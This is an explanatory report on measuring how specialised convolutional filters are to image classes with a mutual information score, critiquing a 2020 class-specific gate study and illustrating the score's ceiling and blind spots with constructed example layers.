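# Measuring the class specialisation of convolutional filters with mutual information

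## Filters, class labels and mutual information

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as plane, cat or truck. Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which consist of layers of small pattern detectors called filters. The filters scan the picture and pass their results to the next layer. Training determines what each filter detects, and some filters end up responding mostly to one class while others respond to many.

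Researchers have proposed several scores for measuring this specialisation. The mutual information score (MIS), introduced in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), has the clearest definition. It measures how much each filter's response reveals about each class, keeps the largest value for each filter and averages those values over a layer. A network is modular if it divides into parts that do separate jobs and depend little on each other. Whether a high MIS is evidence of modularity depends on how the score is calculated.

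### From a filter to one number

A filter is a small grid of weights. The MIT lecture notes chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* starts with a one-dimensional "image" of ten black or white pixels, 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0, and a filter with two weights, −1 and +1. At each position along the row, the filter multiplies the two pixels under it by its weights and adds the products, which gives 0 0 1 0 0 −1 1 −1 0 0. A 1 appears wherever a bright stretch begins, so this filter detects left edges.

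In a working network the weights come from training, the grid has height and width, and the filter also spans all the outputs of the layer before. Sliding it over the image produces a new image, the feature map, which records how strongly the pattern is present at each position. Most networks then set negative values to zero. In the notation of Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, the value of feature map k at position (i, j) is

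f(i, j, k) = max(w_k · x_ij, 0)

where x_ij is the patch of input at that position and w_k holds the weights of filter k. A layer with 64 filters turns every image into 64 feature maps, and the filters of the next layer run over all 64 at once. Early layers therefore pick out bits of edges, and later layers pick out patterns among those patterns.

A feature map is a grid of numbers, and measuring specialisation requires something simpler, so the usual step is to average the map over all its positions. In the ten-pixel example, after the negative values are set to zero, the map has two 1s and eight 0s, so the average is 0.2. From here on, "activation" means this average, which gives one number per filter per image. Shifting the bright stretches sideways would leave the activation at 0.2, which is useful because a plane can appear anywhere in the picture. However, a strong response at a single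 position can give the same activation as a faint response spread over the whole map.

Lin and colleagues introduced this averaging as a layer of the network, called global average pooling. Earlier networks fed the last feature maps into fully connected layers, in which every input has a weight to every output. Their network had one feature map per class in the last layer, and the averages went straight to the step that turns scores into class probabilities. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the test error was 10.41%, against 11.59% for the same network with a fully connected layer in place of the averaging, or 10.88% when dropout, a common guard against overfitting, was added to that version. Lin and colleagues argued that the design forces each map to represent one class.

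Later networks kept the averaging but not the one-to-one match between filters and classes. The three that Liang and colleagues trained have 64 filters in the last convolutional layer for 10 classes, 2,048 for 6, and 512 for 1,000. The third has too few filters for each class to have its own. Which filter goes with which class, if any does, therefore has to be measured.

Studies of class specialisation usually examine the last convolutional layer. If the network averages its feature maps, the final classifying step receives only that layer's activations, so these studies measure something the network uses. Liang and colleagues also expect class-specific filters there because features near the output relate more closely to whole classes than edges and textures do. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found a similar trend in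 fully connected networks, which have neurons instead of filters. Across 50 networks trained on handwritten digits, single neurons carried more information about the class in the deeper hidden layer than in the shallower one. On CIFAR-10 the pattern was less clear, with a small rise between the second and fourth hidden layers. These increases are in the information available from one neuron by itself. A whole layer cannot carry more information about the class than the layer before it, because it computes its output from that layer.

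### Entropy and mutual information

To say how much an activation reveals about a class, one first needs a measure of how uncertain the class is beforehand. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, supplied it. If a variable Y takes the value y with probability p(y), its entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

with the sum running over all possible values. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain, and for n possible outcomes it is largest, at ln n, when all are equally likely. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The class of an image drawn at random from ten equally common classes has an entropy of ln 10, or 2.303 nats.

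Now suppose that somebody reads off the activation A of one filter. Some uncertainty about the class usually remains, and its average over all the values that A can take is the conditional entropy H(Y|A). Mutual information is the difference:

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

Mutual information is zero when activation and class are independent and positive otherwise. *Information measures*, lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, proves that the formula works when only one of the variables is discrete, so the label can be a category while the activation varies continuously. It also proves that any one-to-one rescaling of a variable leaves the mutual information unchanged, so doubling a filter's activations or flipping their sign makes no difference. Mutual information therefore shows that activation and class are related, but not whether the filter's activations are high or low for the class.

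An activation can be informative about two kinds of label. The full class label has one value for each class. The one-vs-rest label for a given class, say plane, is 1 if the image shows a plane and 0 otherwise. Amjad and colleagues used the full label, while the MIS uses the one-vs-rest labels, one for every class. Because a one-vs-rest label is a function of the full label, an activation can never carry more information about the one-vs-rest label than about the full label, and it can carry much less.

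Take ten equally common classes and a plane filter that is on for every plane and off for every other image. Before anyone looks at the filter, the uncertainty about plane against the rest is

−(0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9) = 0.325 nats.

The plane label has an entropy of 0.325 nats, far below the full label's 2.303, because a guess of "not a plane" is already right nine times in ten. The filter removes all of this uncertainty, so it carries 0.325 nats about the plane label. One time in ten the filter is on and the full label is certain. Nine times in ten it is off and nine equally likely classes remain, with entropy ln 9, or 2.197 nats. The filter therefore carries 2.303 − 0.9 × 2.197 = 0.325 nats about the full label, all of it about whether the image shows a plane.

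A filter that is on for five of the ten classes and off for the other five halves the candidates in every case, so it carries 2.303 − ln 5 = 0.693 nats about the full label, more than twice as much as the plane filter. If plane is one of the five classes that turn it on, the filter being off rules out a plane, while its being on makes the chance of a plane one in five and raises the uncertainty about the plane label from 0.325 to 0.500 nats. (A single observation can raise uncertainty, although the average over observations never rises.) The filter is on half the time, so it carries 0.325 − 0.5 × 0.500 = 0.075 nats about the plane label. The same figure holds for each of the other nine classes.

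The cases in between show the two quantities moving in opposite directions:

| Classes for which the filter is on (of 10) | Information about the full label (nats) | Information about any one of those classes (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.186 |
| 3 | 0.611 | 0.134 |
| 4 | 0.673 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.693 | 0.075 |

The pattern reverses when a filter is on for more than five classes. A filter that is on for nine classes and off for planes carries 0.325 nats about the plane label, the same as a filter that is on only for planes, because mutual information does not depend on whether the filter turns on or off for a class.

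The mutual information matrix contains these values for all filters and classes, with a row for each filter and a column for each one-vs-rest label. The plane filter's row has 0.325 under plane and 0.011 under each of the other nine classes, because the filter being on also rules out those classes. The five-class filter has 0.075 in all ten columns. A measure used to find specialised filters should rank the plane filter above the five-class filter, but mutual information with the full label ranks it below.

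Amjad and colleagues also noted that a neuron that singles out one class may have low mutual information with the full label, especially when there are many classes. They therefore added a second measure, which compares the distribution of the neuron's output on each class with the distribution over all images and keeps the largest divergence. In the ten-class example, the plane filter scores ln 10, or 2.303, and the five-class filter scores 0.693. One-vs-rest labels produce the same ranking, but on a scale that shrinks as the number of classes grows.

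### The ceiling

The shrinking scale follows from the definition. The conditional entropy of a discrete label cannot fall below zero, so the information that an activation carries about a label cannot exceed the label's own entropy. For C equally common classes, the entropy of a one-vs-rest label is

(1/C) ln C + (1 − 1/C) ln(C / (C − 1)).

No entry of the mutual information matrix can exceed this value. The MIS is an average of such entries, so it cannot exceed this value either.

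| Equally common classes | Entropy of the full label (nats) | Ceiling: entropy of a one-vs-rest label (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.792 | 0.451 |
| 10 | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| 100 | 4.605 | 0.056 |
| 200 | 5.298 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | 6.908 | 0.008 |

The two columns diverge because adding classes makes the full label harder to guess and any single one-vs-rest label easier. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of classes. The five-class filter is not very specialised, yet it carries 0.075 nats of information about each class in a set of ten. Even a perfectly specialised filter cannot reach that figure on a balanced set of a hundred classes.

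Dividing mutual information by its maximum possible value gives a fairer reading. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*. They clustered texture images by the internal responses of 12 networks, then measured the mutual information between the clusters and 47 equally common, human-labelled texture classes. The best network reached about 2.7 bits, roughly half the maximum of log₂ 47, or about 5.5 bits. This figure describes whole clusterings and the full label, so it can't be compared directly with a single filter's information about one of the 47 classes, which could not exceed about 0.10 nats, or 0.15 bits.

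Unequal class sizes change the maximum possible MIS. A class that makes up 30% of the images has a one-vs-rest entropy of 0.611 nats, and one that makes up half has 0.693 nats, the maximum for any two-valued label. Because the MIS uses only each filter's best class, the layer's limit is the highest one-vs-rest entropy of any class, usually that of the most common class.

A filter reaches the ceiling for a class when its activation value determines, without error, whether the image belongs to that class. The plane filter meets this condition, but a filter could also meet it without being specialised in the ordinary sense. For example, a filter whose activation took ten distinct values, one for each class, would reach the ceiling of 0.325 nats for all ten classes at once.

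### Informative, necessary, modular

Mutual information is measured by observing a network as it runs, so it cannot show what would happen if a filter were missing. To test that, researchers use ablation, in which they switch off a filter or a group of filters and measure what the network can no longer do. Amjad and colleagues replaced the output of each ablated neuron with zero. In a few cases they used its average value instead, and the networks then performed slightly better. The choice matters because zero may be an unusual value for a filter that is nearly always on, in which case part of the damage comes from giving the next layer unusual input.

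The choice of metric after removing a filter also matters. If removing a filter ruins only the recognition of planes, overall accuracy drops by at most ten percentage points with ten balanced classes, and by at most a tenth of a point with a thousand. Per-class accuracy would show the damage clearly.

These tools make it possible to distinguish three claims that are easily confused in discussions of specialised filters: that a filter is informative about a class, that the network needs the filter for that class, and that the network is modular.

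A filter can be informative and unnecessary. The simplest case is a plane filter to which the final layer gives a weight of zero: it has the full 0.325 nats, and switching it off changes nothing. A likelier case is duplication. If six filters all respond to planes, the remaining five may well cover for any one that goes missing. Amjad and colleagues considered redundancy of this sort common enough that they did not rely on ablating neurons one at a time, and removed them cumulatively in order of rank. Liang and colleagues found that a standard network, one trained without any pressure towards class-specific filters, still recognised planes after they had removed the tenth of its filters with the highest average activation for planes. (High average activation is not the same as high information, so that test bears on the point only loosely.)

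A filter can also be necessary while carrying little information about any class. Four on/off filters have 16 possible patterns, enough to give each of ten classes its own, and one can choose the patterns so that each filter is on for exactly five classes. Every entry in the mutual information matrix is then 0.075, less than a quarter of the ceiling. Yet the network needs all four filters, because removing any one leaves only eight patterns for ten classes, which makes some classes impossible to tell apart. A measure that takes filters one by one misses the information in their combination. Amjad and colleagues themselves warn that quantities computed from individual neurons cannot give a complete picture.

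Modularity concerns how the whole network is organised, so the MIS cannot establish it from the activations of one layer and the image labels. Even if every filter in the last layer served a single class, and the network could not recognise that class without it, each filter would still take input from all the feature maps of the previous layer. All ten classes might therefore depend on the same edges, textures and shapes detected in earlier layers, and damage there could impair recognition of every class. A network could also have separate parts for shape and colour without any filter being specific to a class. To establish modularity, a researcher would have to identify the parts, switch one off, check that only its function is lost, and measure how strongly the parts feed into each other.

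## The 2020 study that introduced the score

Before 2020, at least two groups had used information measures to describe or shape what individual filters detect. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) scored a filter by the entropy of the classes among the inputs that activate it strongly. Low values mean specialisation. A filter that responds only to planes has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to five classes has an entropy of ln 5, or 1.609 nats. Because the score counts only the inputs that turn the filter on, a filter that is on for every class except planes gets ln 9, or 2.197 nats, close to the maximum of 2.303 for ten classes. It is scored as barely specialised, although it identifies planes perfectly by being off.

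Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2018), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, used mutual information in training. They wanted each filter in a high layer to represent one part of an object, such as a head, without anyone marking the parts in the training images. For each filter, they added a term to the loss that training minimises. The term decreases as the mutual information between the filter's feature maps and a set of templates increases. All but one of the templates describe a map with a single peak, each at a different position, and the other describes the map expected when the part is absent. Unlike the average of a feature map, this mutual information depends on where in the map the filter responds.

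Liang and colleagues were interested in classes instead of parts. They wanted to reduce "filter-class entanglement", which they define as an "intricate many-to-many correspondence between filters and classes". They designed a training method to do this, the class-specific gate, and introduced the MIS to show that the method had worked. The MIS was first used to compare two networks trained on the same images, so its dependence on the number of classes didn't matter much there.

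### The class-specific gate

The gate is a table of numbers between 0 and 1, with a row for each class and a column for each filter in the last convolutional layer. A 1 means that the filter belongs to the class, and a 0 means that it does not. Here is an invented gate for three classes and four filters:

| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Filter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
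| Ship | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

During training, an image can take either of two paths through the network. The standard path sends the feature maps of the last convolutional layer straight to averaging and classification. The gated path first multiplies each feature map by the corresponding number in the row for the image's true label. Suppose a picture of a plane produces activations of 2.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 1.0. The standard path passes on all four, while the gated path passes on 2.0, 0, 0 and 0.8, so the network must classify the image using filters 1 and 4 alone. Both paths use the same filters and final classifying step.

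Liang and colleagues describe an ideal case in which every column of the gate contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. They call the filters "ideally class-specific" if some gate of this form barely affects how well the network classifies. They relaxed this ideal for training because several classes often share a feature, as planes and ships might share a plain blue background, and because gradient descent, which improves a network by many small adjustments, cannot work on entries that jump between 0 and 1. The relaxed rule allows intermediate values and requires only that each column contain at least one 1. Filter 4 in the example satisfies the relaxed rule but not the ideal one.

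Without a further constraint, training could set every entry to 1, and the gate would do nothing. A sparsity penalty prevents this by applying whenever the sum of the gate's entries exceeds a chosen limit g. The sum can never fall below the number of filters, because each column has at least one 1. In the example, the sum is 4.8 and the minimum is 4. With g set to 4.5, the penalty would act on the excess of 0.3 and could permanently reduce only the 0.8 entry.

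The full training problem is to choose the network's weights θ and the gate G so as to minimise

L(θ, G) = CE(y, ŷ) + λ₁ CE(y, ŷ^G) + λ₂ d(‖G‖₁, g)

where y is the true label, ŷ and ŷ^G are the class probabilities from the standard and gated paths, and CE is the cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the probability given to the correct class falls. The last term is the sparsity penalty on the gate's total ‖G‖₁. The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the gated path and the penalty count.

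Neither path would produce class-specific filters by itself. The standard path is ordinary training, which does not make filters specialise in a class. On the gated path, the true label determines which filters are let through, so a filter's output can reveal the class even if the filter has detected nothing. If filter 1 gave an activation of 1 for every picture, for example, its output would reach the classifier only for planes, and the network could use it to recognise them. The same filter would be useless on the standard path, because its activation never changes. To do well on both paths, the network needs filters that respond to planes, concentrated among those the gate opens for planes.

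Liang, Ouyang and colleagues explain the effect similarly in *Appendix for Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*. The gated path blocks a cat filter whenever the image shows a plane. For the two paths to give similar outputs, the cat filter should also respond as little as possible to planes on the standard path.

Liang and colleagues alternated between the two paths during training, rather than running every image through both and minimising the whole sum at once. They expected training on both at once to work badly, because the gated path blocks most filters and so produces much weaker training signals than the standard path. In some epochs (passes through the training images), all images take the standard path, and only the ordinary classification loss adjusts the weights. In the others, all images take the gated path, and the gated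 loss and the penalty adjust both the weights and the gate.

After each adjustment in a gated epoch, the method restores the gate to its allowed form by dividing each column by its largest entry and then setting negative values to zero. If a step leaves filter 4 with 0.6 for plane, 0.9 for ship and −0.1 for cat, the column becomes 0.67, 1 and 0. Liang and colleagues found that accuracy rose and fell early in training as they alternated between the two paths, but settled slightly higher than when they trained both together.

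One in three epochs was gated on both CIFAR-10, which had 200 epochs, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, which had 120. On the third dataset, animals from the PASCAL VOC 2010 collection, the first 10 of 150 epochs were standard and two in three of the rest were gated.

The gate cannot operate during testing because it needs the true label, which the network has to predict. Liang and colleagues therefore test with the standard path only. During testing, a gated network has the same structure as a standard one, so any difference in its filters comes from training.

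Earlier methods for training class-specific filters fixed the assignment in advance and gave every class the same number of filters. The gate can learn the assignment, with the limit g controlling how much sharing is allowed. The range of gate totals that Liang and colleagues report implies that the limit for the main CIFAR-10 network was 64, equal to the number of filters. That left no room for sharing, and the trained gate had an average entry of 0.1000, the lowest possible value with ten classes, so each filter had ended up with one class. Yet in a survey of 20 gated networks on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues found that each class tended to have about six filters to itself, while about four filters were shared between classes. Those networks presumably had a looser limit.

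### The matrix and the score

To check that the filters had become class-specific, Liang and colleagues computed the mutual information matrix. Its entry for filter k and class c is

M_kc = I(a_k ; 1[y = c])

where a_k is the filter's activation and 1[y = c] is the one-vs-rest label for class c. For the CIFAR-10 network the matrix has 64 rows and 10 columns. They estimated each entry from a sample of images with a standard function in scikit-learn, a widely used software library. For a layer of K filters, the score is then

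MIS = (1/K) Σ_k max_c M_kc

If a layer contained only the perfect plane filter and the five-class filter from the earlier examples, its MIS would be (0.325 + 0.075)/2 = 0.200 nats.

The written description of the matrix differs from the formula. Liang and colleagues write twice that they measure the mutual information between a filter's activation and the "prediction" on each class, but y in the formula is the label, and they use a different symbol for the network's predictions everywhere else. The two versions would give different results when the network misclassifies an image. Suppose a ship looks so much like a plane that the plane filter activates and the network predicts "plane". The activation agrees with the prediction but not with the label, so the image would tend to raise a score based on predictions and lower one based on labels. Using labels means the score describes how filters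 relate to what is in the picture rather than to the network's decisions. This account follows the formula because it is more exact.

Liang and colleagues interpret a higher MIS as higher class-specificity, and therefore as lower filter-class entanglement. They claim that gated training lowers this entanglement and makes the network easier to interpret, but not that it makes the network modular. They hoped that filters would divide up the work in a similar way to stem cells, which develop into cells with specialised functions. However, entanglement in their sense concerns only the match between the filters of one layer and the classes.

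### Accuracy and scores

The networks were all ResNets, a common family of convolutional networks whose names include the number of layers. These are the results for the two datasets with the clearest contrast, with the ceiling for equally common classes added:

| Dataset and network | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, gated | MIS, standard | MIS, gated | Ceiling (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 0.9169 | 0.9192 | 0.1119 | 0.1603 | 0.325 |
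| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 0.6976 | 0.6784 | 0.5514 | 0.6259 | 0.008 |

On CIFAR-10 the gate raised the average score by 0.0484 nats, or 43%. The average rose from 34% of the ceiling in the standard network to 49% in the gated one, where the ceiling is the score of a filter that identifies its best class perfectly. On the scale of the noiseless on/off filters in the previous section, the gated average lies between the scores of filters for two and three classes, and the standard average between those for three and four. Real filters vary in strength and make mistakes, so a filter could also score 0.16 nats, the gated average, by responding unreliably to a single class.

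The gate assigned every filter in this network to exactly one class, but the filters carried only about half the possible information about their best class. Part of the reason may be that the gate limits what a filter can contribute only on the gated path. On the standard path, the filter can still respond a little to other classes, as long as the classifier can sort out the result. Liang and colleagues found that the strongest entries of the gate and of the mutual information matrix almost coincided. The gate therefore seems to have determined which class each filter would be most informative about, even if it did not remove the filter's responses to the others.

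The gain in accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.23 percentage points, and Liang and colleagues give one figure for each network, with no spread over repeated runs. A difference that small could easily come from chance in training. In another experiment, which tested resistance to deliberately altered images, Liang and colleagues report accuracies of 88.03% and 88.85% on unaltered images for what they describe as the same pair of networks. That is about three points below the figures in the main table. They give no reason, though a smaller set of test images would be one possible explanation. They also trained larger ResNets on CIFAR-10 and state that these supported the same conclusion, but without publishing scores for them. (A second group later re-tested the gate.)

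The study's PASCAL VOC experiment used a ResNet152 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on cropped objects from six classes (bird, cat, dog, cow, horse and sheep). Accuracy was 0.8429 with standard training and 0.8506 with the gate. The test set had only 1,700 objects, so the difference is 13 objects. The gated network again had the higher MIS.

The gate may not be the only cause of the difference in scores on PASCAL. According to the published appendix, Liang and colleagues kept most of the pretrained network fixed and retrained only the last two blocks, the classifier and the gate. In a revised version of the paper, however, they describe fixing the first two of four main stages for standard training and the first three for gated training. If the revised description is right, more of the standard network could change during training, and this could account for some of the difference.

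The gate clearly reduced accuracy only on ImageNet, by 1.92 percentage points. Liang and colleagues nevertheless describe their gated networks as comparable to standard ones or slightly better, and conclude that the method works without sacrificing accuracy. That description fits the results on CIFAR-10 and PASCAL but not on ImageNet.

One possible cause is how sparse the gate was. The ImageNet network has 512 filters for 1,000 classes, and the average entry in its trained gate was 0.0016, so the entries add up to about 820. Since no entry is larger than 1, at least 150 classes cannot have had even one fully open filter. On the gated path, the network had to recognise those classes from partly blocked filters, if any. The penalty did not make the gate this sparse, because the limit g allowed an average entry of 0.1. Liang and colleagues attribute the sparsity to the step that restores the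 gate to its allowed form. When the largest entry in a column grows beyond 1, the step divides the column by that entry, which shrinks all the others. This can happen repeatedly during training.

### The ImageNet scores exceed the ceiling

The reported ImageNet scores of 0.5514 and 0.6259 cannot be values of the MIS as Liang and colleagues define it, measured in nats on ImageNet with its usual balance of classes. They are about 70 and 79 times the ceiling, which is 0.0079 nats before rounding.

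Liang and colleagues do not mention a different unit, a different sample or any rescaling for ImageNet in the paper or its appendix. They write only that they sampled images and labels "across the dataset". The introductory page of their released code gives directions only for the PASCAL experiments. The discrepancy remains unexplained, and the remaining step is to check which candidate explanations could produce numbers of this size.

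Measuring in bits instead of nats would raise the ceiling only to 0.011. Uneven class sizes would have to be extreme, because a one-vs-rest label has an entropy of 0.6259 nats only if one class makes up about 32% of the images. Restricting the sample to a few equally common classes would work only with three or fewer, since the ceiling is 0.637 nats for three and 0.562 for four. Even with three, the 512 filters would have to be almost perfectly specialised on average. Estimation error can push a value above its true limit, but it is unlikely to explain an average this far above it.

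The conflict would disappear if the score used the full label instead of the one-vs-rest labels. With 1,000 classes, the full label has an entropy of 6.908 nats, and 0.6259 would be 9% of that. But each filter would then have a single value, so there would be no largest entry to choose. The ImageNet figures could instead be shares of the ceiling, which would mean the networks reached 55% and 63% of it. This would be a sensible way to report the score, but Liang and colleagues never describe such a step. If they applied it only to ImageNet, the figures in the same column of their table measure different things, and if they applied it throughout, the CIFAR-10 networks reached only 11% and 16% of their ceiling.

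The discrepancy between "prediction" and label offers a third possibility, that the second variable was the predicted probability of a class. This probability varies continuously, so the entropy of the one-vs-rest label does not limit how much information an activation can carry about it. Replacing the true class with the predicted class would not help much, since a yes-or-no variable that is rarely "yes" has low entropy either way. However, Liang and colleagues state that the second variable is categorical, and the function they used expects a categorical target.

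The gated network has the higher of the two ImageNet scores. If the same calculation produced both, the gate may well have increased some kind of association between filters and classes. But the size of the increase has no clear meaning, and one cannot conclude from scores of 0.6259 on ImageNet and 0.1603 on CIFAR-10 that filters specialise more on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 scores lie below their ceiling and fit the definition, so they are usable, although an unexplained fault in one row of a table is a reason for some caution about the others.

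### Removing the plane filters

The most direct evidence that the gate changed how the network works comes from ablation. Liang and colleagues removed every filter whose gate entry for planes was above 0.5 from the gated CIFAR-10 network, then computed a confusion matrix, which shows how often the network assigns images of each class to each answer. The gated network could no longer recognise planes, whereas the standard network still could after its own ablation. The same contrast appeared when they removed the filters for the first and sixth classes together. They concluded that the filters assigned to a class are indispensable for recognising it, because the remaining filters respond mainly to other classes and cannot replace them.

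Liang and colleagues tested the two networks differently. In the gated network, they removed all the filters that training had assigned to planes. The standard network has no gate, so they removed the 10% of filters with the highest average activation for planes, or about six of the 64. The number removed was probably similar, since 64 filters shared among ten classes is 6.4 each, but the method of choosing them was very different. Ranking by average activation could have removed filters that carry little or no information about planes and kept filters that detect planes well. For example, a filter with an average activation of 5 for planes and 5 for everything else ranks above a filter with 2 for planes and 0 for everything else, even though the first carries little or no information about planes and the second may be the best plane detector in the layer.

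Part of the contrast may therefore come from removing the wrong filters in the standard network. A fairer test would have ranked the filters of both networks by their mutual information with the plane label and removed the same number from each. This would also have linked the ablation to the MIS, because the ranking would have used the score's own matrix. The experiment is good evidence that the gated network needs its plane filters, but weaker evidence that the standard network has no comparable group.

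The effect on the other nine classes matters as much for modularity as the effect on planes. If the network still classifies cats and trucks as well after the plane filters are removed, the last layer has something like a separable part for planes. Liang and colleagues show the confusion matrices as images, but they discuss only the classes whose filters they removed and do not give accuracies for the rest.

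They also examined the gated network's mistakes. For each class, they averaged the activations of all 64 filters over the images of that class and compared the resulting list of 64 numbers with each row of the gate using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. For correctly classified images, the activations of each class matched that class's own row best. For misclassified images, the match was much less clear, and similarity was high between pairs such as car and truck or ship and plane. They explain that images with features of two classes activate the filters of both. They add that this supports the idea that specialisation helps accuracy, but an analysis of errors in a single gated network is weak evidence for that, particularly given the ImageNet result.

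### Locating objects and resisting altered images

Liang and colleagues used the PASCAL animals to test whether class-specific filters respond where their object is in the picture. They enlarged a filter's feature map to the size of the image, kept the region of strong response, and compared it with the true outline of the animal by dividing the area common to both regions by the area covered by either. For birds, single filters averaged 0.3266 in the gated network and 0.2858 in the standard one. When the maps of all the filters were combined, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.3489 and 0.3458. The standard network therefore had about as much information on where the bird was, but it was spread over more filters. For cows, the gated network kept an advantage even with the maps combined, at 0.3972 against 0.3516.

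The gated network was also more resistant to adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. Two kinds of attack succeeded 14% and 15% of the time against the standard CIFAR-10 network and 2% of the time against the gated one. Liang and colleagues guess that gated training changes the distances within and between classes, but acknowledge that this needs further verification. The gains were smaller in a separate test, in which they trained a classifier to detect adversarial images from the activations throughout the network. With 500 training images per class, the error rates for three attacks fell from 4.76% to 4.50%, from 5.03% to 4.52% and from 7.33% to 7.03%.

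These results help in judging whether gated training is useful. They provide little evidence about the MIS, because Liang and colleagues compare only one gated and one standard network in each case, so any property that differs between the two will appear to correlate with the score.

### Correlations between filter weights

The last group of experiments examines the filters' weights, which determine what each filter takes from the previous layer. For these experiments, Liang and colleagues trained new networks in which they fixed the gate by hand. In the ResNet20, each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes had six filters to itself, and all classes shared the remaining four. In AlexNet, an older network, each class had 25 filters and all classes shared six. The results therefore come from networks whose filters were divided more cleanly among classes than those of the network with the MIS of 0.1603.

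They then computed the cosine between the weights of every pair of filters. High values were scattered without an obvious pattern in the standard networks but concentrated in blocks in the gated networks, where filters for the same class had similar weights and filters for different classes had cosines near zero. Liang and colleagues' intuitive explanation is that training pushes a filter for planes to respond strongly to plane features in the previous layer, and pushes filters for other classes not to respond to them. This tends to put the two sets of weights at right angles.

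To summarise the pattern in one number, Liang and colleagues selected the filters that each class activates most strongly, six per class in the ResNet20, and averaged the cosines between the groups of different classes. The average in the gated networks was about half that in the standard ones. However, in a standard network the same filter can be among the top six for two classes, and its cosine with itself is 1. With six filters per group, a single shared filter adds 1/36, or 0.028, to the average for that pair of classes. Some of the difference between the networks may therefore reflect filters that serve two classes rather than a resemblance between separate filters. Both are entanglement as the study uses the term, but only a resemblance between separate filters is redundancy.

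Filters with orthogonal weights can still depend on the same earlier layers, so orthogonality alone does not show modularity. Suppose the previous layer has two feature maps, p and q, and one filter computes p + q while another computes p − q. The cosine between their weights, (1, 1) and (1, −1), is zero, but both filters use both maps, and damage to p would disturb them equally.

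## Constructed layers that show what the average hides

On CIFAR-10, the gated network of 2020 had an MIS of 0.1603 nats and the standard network 0.1119. Very different layers can produce either figure, including layers that recognise only one class. The simplest way to see this is to construct small layers with fully known behaviour and calculate their scores by hand. Researchers who study disentangled representations, in which each number should describe one property of the input, test their measures in a similar way. For example, *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) uses hand-made representations instead of learned ones to include typical failures.

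The layers below are invented, and the arithmetic on them is this report's own. There are ten equally common classes, so the ceiling is 0.325 nats. Unless stated otherwise, each filter is either on or off, without noise, so it responds the same way to every image of a class.

### Filters that respond to several classes

Suppose a filter is on for s of C equally common classes, and consider one of those s classes. When the filter is off, the image is certainly not in that class. When it is on, which happens a fraction s/C of the time, the chance that the image is in the class is 1/s. With h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no variable, the filter's information about the class is

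I = h(1/C) − (s/C) h(1/s)

The first term is the ceiling, and the second is the uncertainty that remains when the filter is on. For two classes out of ten, this gives 0.186 nats, as in the earlier table.

The formula gives the filter's largest entry in the mutual information matrix when s is at most half of C. When s is larger, C − s replaces s in the formula, because the filter then gives the most information about the classes that turn it off.

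### Five layers and their scores

The plane-only layer has 64 perfect detectors, all for planes. The half-idle layer has 32 perfect detectors, spread over all ten classes, and 32 filters that carry no information about any class. In the two-class layer, each of the 64 filters is on for exactly two classes.

The binary layer has only four filters. The classes are numbered from 0 to 9 in four-digit binary, so class 6 is 0110, and each filter is on for the classes that have a 1 in its digit. The first filter is on for two classes (8 and 9), the second and third for four classes each, and the last for the five odd-numbered classes. Their best entries are 0.186, 0.100, 0.100 and 0.075, which average 0.115. The inverted layer has ten filters, one per class, and each is on for every class except its own.

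| Layer | MIS (nats) | Share of ceiling | Joint information about the full label (nats, out of 2.303) | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane-only | 0.325 | 100% | 0.325 | 20% |
| Half-idle | 0.163 | 50% | 2.303 | 100% |
| Two-class, five separate pairs | 0.186 | 57% | 1.609 | 50% |
| Two-class, overlapping pairs | 0.186 | 57% | 2.303 | 100% |
| Binary | 0.115 | 36% | 2.303 | 100% |
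| Inverted | 0.325 | 100% | 2.303 | 100% |

The last two columns treat all the filters of a layer as a single variable. The plane-only layer has the highest possible MIS, yet a classifier that used it could recognise only planes and would have to guess among the other nine classes. It would classify all the planes and one in nine of the other images correctly, or 20% overall. Amjad and colleagues describe the same problem for their own selectivity measure, which also uses only each neuron's best class. If one class is particularly easy to recognise, it may be the best class for every neuron in the layer, and the measure then does not reflect how well the layer separates the other classes.

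The two-class layer has two rows to show that its score doesn't depend on how the classes are paired. If plane always goes with ship, car with truck and so on, no filter can separate the members of a pair. If the pairs overlap in a ring (plane and ship, ship and car, car and truck, and so on), each class activates a different combination of filters, so the layer can identify all ten. Both versions have a higher MIS than the half-idle layer, even though half the filters in the half-idle layer are perfectly specialised and none in the two-class layer are.

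The binary layer identifies every class with the fewest possible filters. Its MIS is the lowest in the table and close to that of the standard CIFAR-10 network. The MIS also depends on which binary pattern each class gets. It falls from 0.115 to 0.075 with the patterns described earlier, which turn each filter on for five classes.

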